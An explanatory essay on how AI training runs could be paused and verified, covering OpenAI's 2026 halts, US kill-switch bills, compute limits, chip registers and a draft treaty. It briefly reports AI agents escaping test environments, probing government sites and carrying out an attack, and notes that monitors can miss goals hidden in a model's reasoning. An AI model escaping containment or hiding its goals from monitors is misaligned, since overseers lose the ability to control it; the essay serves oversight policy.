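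Deciding to pause a training run can take much longer than stopping it. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had to pause the job unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always reveal its actual goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By November, the system paused a job automatically if a model reached the internet.

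Both halts were far too short to slow AI development much, but they show that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work in the middle of a close race. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and some of that burden continues after the halt. The company estimates that monitoring a job adds about 20% to the computing it uses. In a 90-day reinforcement-learning run that uses 80% of its computing to generate text, that is equivalent to about 14 days of the run, as long as the August pause.

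OpenAI itself chose which jobs to stop and when they could safely restart, so the halts are weak evidence of how a developer would respond to an order it opposed. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not follow OpenAI's example. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, and that neither company was stopping development altogether.

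Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI for the dates of its pauses. The company disclosed the August pause when it was apparently already over. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the second pause hours after a company disclosure on Friday 25 September, but in November OpenAI gave a start date five days earlier. The company may have announced the pause late, but the public had no independent way to check.

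### Where an authority could act

An authority that could not rely on a voluntary halt would have four main points at which to intervene.

| Point of action | Speed | Legal basis in the United States | Effect on other users | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Seconds to minutes | Court orders; new powers in several bills | Small if only training stops | Weights, checkpoints, chips and staff |
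| Cloud operator | Minutes to hours | Contracts; a compulsory halt would probably need a new law | Customers sharing the site may lose service | The same, but the operator controls the chips |
| Electricity supply | Minutes, unless the site has its own power | Rules for grid emergencies and terms of service | Everything at the site stops | Weights, checkpoints, chips and staff |
| Chip supply | Months to years | Export controls; limits on domestic sales would probably need a new law | All buyers of the chips | Existing chips, weights, checkpoints and staff |

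Only the developer reliably knows what each computing job is, so it can stop a single training run and leave its products working. The authority would then depend on the developer to identify every job the order covers.

A cloud operator can withdraw machines from a customer that refuses to stop. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies to keep records and enforce rules, because they know who is renting how many accelerators and for how long. The companies usually know less about what the customer is computing. The approach provides no independent check on Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which train on their own machines. A developer that uses several suppliers, such as Anthropic, could move a run from one to another unless the order covered all of them.

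Cutting the electricity supply is the crudest option, because a utility can't switch off one training job without also interrupting customers' requests at the same site. Sites with gas turbines could continue without the grid. American curtailment rules exist to keep the grid stable, and even those face legal limits. FERC, for example, rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan. A utility would have a much weaker legal case if it cut off a site because of what its chips were calculating, when the site posed no threat to the grid.

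Controls on chips act slowly because they don't affect existing chips. If chip production halted, progress in the first year would still be an estimated 30% to 53% of normal. The United States has used export controls on advanced AI chips since 2022, but these were aimed at foreign buyers, mainly in China, while most of the largest training sites are in the United States.

Chips could also enforce a pause directly. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip can do only a limited amount of computing before it needs a new digital licence from a regulator. If the regulator did nothing, the chip would stop, whereas a pause usually ends as soon as the authority stops enforcing it. But chips already in data centres were not built for this scheme, and a government could not rely on it until engineers had shown that owners cannot bypass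 it.

### Powers in the American bills

Several American proposals would let the government order a halt. The most direct is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced in July 2026. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Possible triggers include a model that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown order, and conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

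The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such models, and generally applies to models whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, a company would have to be able to stop a model answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down completely. It would also have to report an incident within 15 days. The shutdown requirements mostly concern models in use and, like OpenAI's stop system, may not apply to pre-training.

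The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day. That is not much more than the $14 million a day it costs to leave a gigawatt of equipment idle, and about half the $41 million a day ($15 billion a year) that Anthropic could pay SpaceXAI for rented computing. A company that expected a large advantage from finishing its model might decide to pay the fine.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored in the U.S. House by Representative Jay Obernolte, is meant to provide federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong essay, the act's emergency powers apply only to catastrophic risks, which include events with 50 or more deaths or serious injuries.

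Other proposals focus on releases. Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In June, Anthropic published a framework under which the government could block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies whose revenue or research spending exceeds certain levels (Quartz, 2026). The power to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's models carried it out during internal tests.

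Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). California followed with recommendations on 18 November, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced another proposal the next day in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* examined three of the proposals for emergency shutdown powers and noted on 23 November that none was law.

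President Trump has shown little interest in a general halt. He said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. But earlier in the summer the White House had abruptly restricted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic over possible security risks, which suggests that the executive can delay a release without waiting for Congress. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and asked the court to require safeguards.

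OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The emergency bills would instead let a run continue until the government had made a case for stopping it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act jointly, with governments supporting them by helping with monitoring. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want rules that also bind its rivals, since it says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its latest proposal does not specify the level at which a developer would have to stop or the test it would then have to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

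### How outsiders could check a pause

A pause is easiest to check when the whole site shuts down, because an electricity meter is enough to show that the site is drawing almost no power and so is not training a large model. Most pauses would let the site keep serving customers, and a meter reading would then be very little help in telling whether training had stopped.

A GPU can draw about the same power whether it is training a model or answering a question, so an inspector may not be able to tell which from the amount of power used. Synchronous training produces distinctive power swings, while demand from users follows the time of day, but the measures that protect the grid from these swings also hide them from the inspector. During reinforcement learning, most of the machines may be generating text, as they would for customers.

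A forbidden run could also be a very small part of a site's consumption. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. One per cent of the computing capacity at Abilene is equal to about 10,000 H100s, which could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day

A training run using 1% of a data center's load would pass 10²⁴ operations, the limit in one draft treaty, in less than three days. An inspector with only a power meter would have to notice that 1% of the load had switched to training, even though the total load varies by more than that with the weather and the number of users.

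Satellite images can reveal a large undeclared building, and thermal images may show whether it is operating, but neither shows which programs it runs. More than half of the world's AI computing is outside the sites that Epoch AI tracks, so a map of the largest sites would be incomplete.

A chip register would record the serial number, owner and location of every accelerator. Inspectors would not need to find all of them. If a share f of the registered chips is missing and the inspectors look for n chips at random, the chance that they discover at least one gap is

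P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips on a site's register are missing, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million. The method works only for chips on the register. To find unregistered chips, inspectors would have to compare the register with factory and sales records.

The next step is to check what the registered chips do. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this for training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer saves checkpoints during the run, along with the data and code used to get from each one to the next. An inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the first and compares the result with the second. A developer that had lied about the data or the amount of training would struggle to produce records that passed.

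With 20-second steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps, a 90-day run has about 3,900 segments. If 5% of them were false, repeating 60 segments would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false one, by the same formula, and would use about 1.5% of the run's computing. The inspectors would have to allow for small differences in rounding between machines. They would also have to establish what the chips did the rest of the time, since a developer could hand over an honest record of one run and leave out another.

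This kind of inspection exposes the developer's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, treats this as a central problem for agreements between states, because each side has to prove that it is complying without revealing its models, methods or military work. One answer is to run the inspection inside a sealed computer that reports only whether the record matches, but it is hard to build a computer that two rival governments both trust.

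*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A state trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but stress that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

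Human sources could matter most in the early years. During a halt at OpenAI or Google, hundreds of people would know whether training had stopped, and a secret run would need many of them to keep quiet. If a pause had to begin next month, governments would have to rely on meters, physical inspections, company records and staff, and accept that they might miss small violations.

### A draft treaty

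*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, is one of the most complete proposals for a long pause. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI systems considered safe.

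The limits depend on the number of operations. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take to reach each limit.

| Training | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Allowed | 18 days |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed under monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than 5 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned | More than 6 months |

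Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft sets the figure so low because a group of chips small enough to stay outside the system would need years to complete a banned run, as the times in the table show. The treaty would also monitor chip production, so that new chips enter the register when they leave the factory, and would let inspectors investigate suspicious sites.

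These limits are far below current practice. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3 405B in 2024, 38 times the draft's upper limit. The whole Abilene site could reach that limit in about 41 minutes. Any large data centre that stayed open to serve customers could therefore break the treaty within about an hour, so the agreement would depend almost entirely on continuous checks of what the chips were doing. Until such checks worked, the safest course would be to switch off most of the chips, which would end many of the services that the draft is meant to preserve.

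The restrictions on research exist because a fixed compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising two- to sixfold each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve as much as one of 8 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ today. The higher figure is well above the total used to train Llama 3. But research is much harder to monitor than chips, since a small team can develop an idea with modest equipment. A ban would also restrict what scientists may study and publish.

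Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in 2025, but they acknowledge that new methods could undermine it and that the political will did not exist. The draft also provides for protective action against states that try to build superintelligence anyway. Such action could carry the same risk of war as deterrence by sabotage.

### Objections and replies

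A developer could try to evade limits by splitting a run between many small sites that exchange results only occasionally. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in 90 days takes

10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 320 H100s

which is 20 groups of 16, each small enough to escape the draft treaty's monitoring. This is a real gap, though memory narrows it. If each group has to hold a complete copy of the model and the optimizer's state, 16 H100s have room for about 90 billion weights at most. Splitting one copy across several groups would require much faster links between them. The gap is also far too small for a frontier run. The largest one that Epoch AI projects for late 2027 would use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or more than 150,000 such groups. Limits on computing are therefore better at stopping the next frontier model than at stopping somebody from repeating an old one.

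On-site power makes it harder to enforce a pause through the grid. This matters little inside a country with working courts, because the authority can order the operator to pause and, if necessary, send officials to the building. Turbines and gas pipelines are also easy to see and usually need permits. In another country, the authority can't use the grid or the courts, so it has to rely on agreements, trade restrictions or force.

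Hidden chips are a more serious problem. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Supporters of registers reply that very few companies make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, so governments could count new chips at the source. That would not recover the chips already missing. As long as the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, a hidden stock's share of it halves in the same time. A treaty that stopped chip production would end this decline, so a country with a secret reserve could keep its advantage until the chips wore out.

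Others object that a halt would harm the businesses, hospitals and individuals who use AI services, but the amount of harm depends on what the authority stops. OpenAI's halts applied to training and evaluation, while a power cut would stop everything at the site. The narrower order would harm users much less, but it is harder to verify because the chips keep running. It also gives the developer more computing for customers, whose payments help it buy the chips for its next run. To get both a reliable check and uninterrupted services, an authority could move training and customer services to separate sites and close the training sites. Developers would then no longer be able to shift chips between the two, as Anthropic did when it trained in the evenings.

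A government could also abuse the power to halt AI, using it to punish a company that criticised it or to favour a competitor. Foreign customers also worry that the American government could cut off systems their economies depend on. In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to counter talk of a US "kill switch", according to Reuters reporting cited by Politico. Chip licences would increase this concern, because whoever issued them could disable computers around the world, and an attacker who stole the signing keys might be able to do the same. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

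Clear legal limits would reduce the danger. A law could name the evidence that justifies an order, make the order expire after a fixed time unless a court renews it, and require the government to publish its reasons. Strict conditions could cause delay, however, and a court that needed a week to decide would be too slow if a model was already attacking other systems. A short emergency halt, with court review afterwards, would deal with that case. Training could tolerate such a halt, since a developer that won in court could resume from its checkpoint having lost a few days.

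Bureau of AI raises a more practical doubt about whether anyone will know what evidence triggers an order, who has the authority to act and whether the shutdown procedure works. Regulators could answer much of this with drills in which they order an unannounced halt, compare the developer's records with the site's power use and then let the run resume. A one-hour drill would take up about 0.05% of a 90-day run, plus the time to restart.
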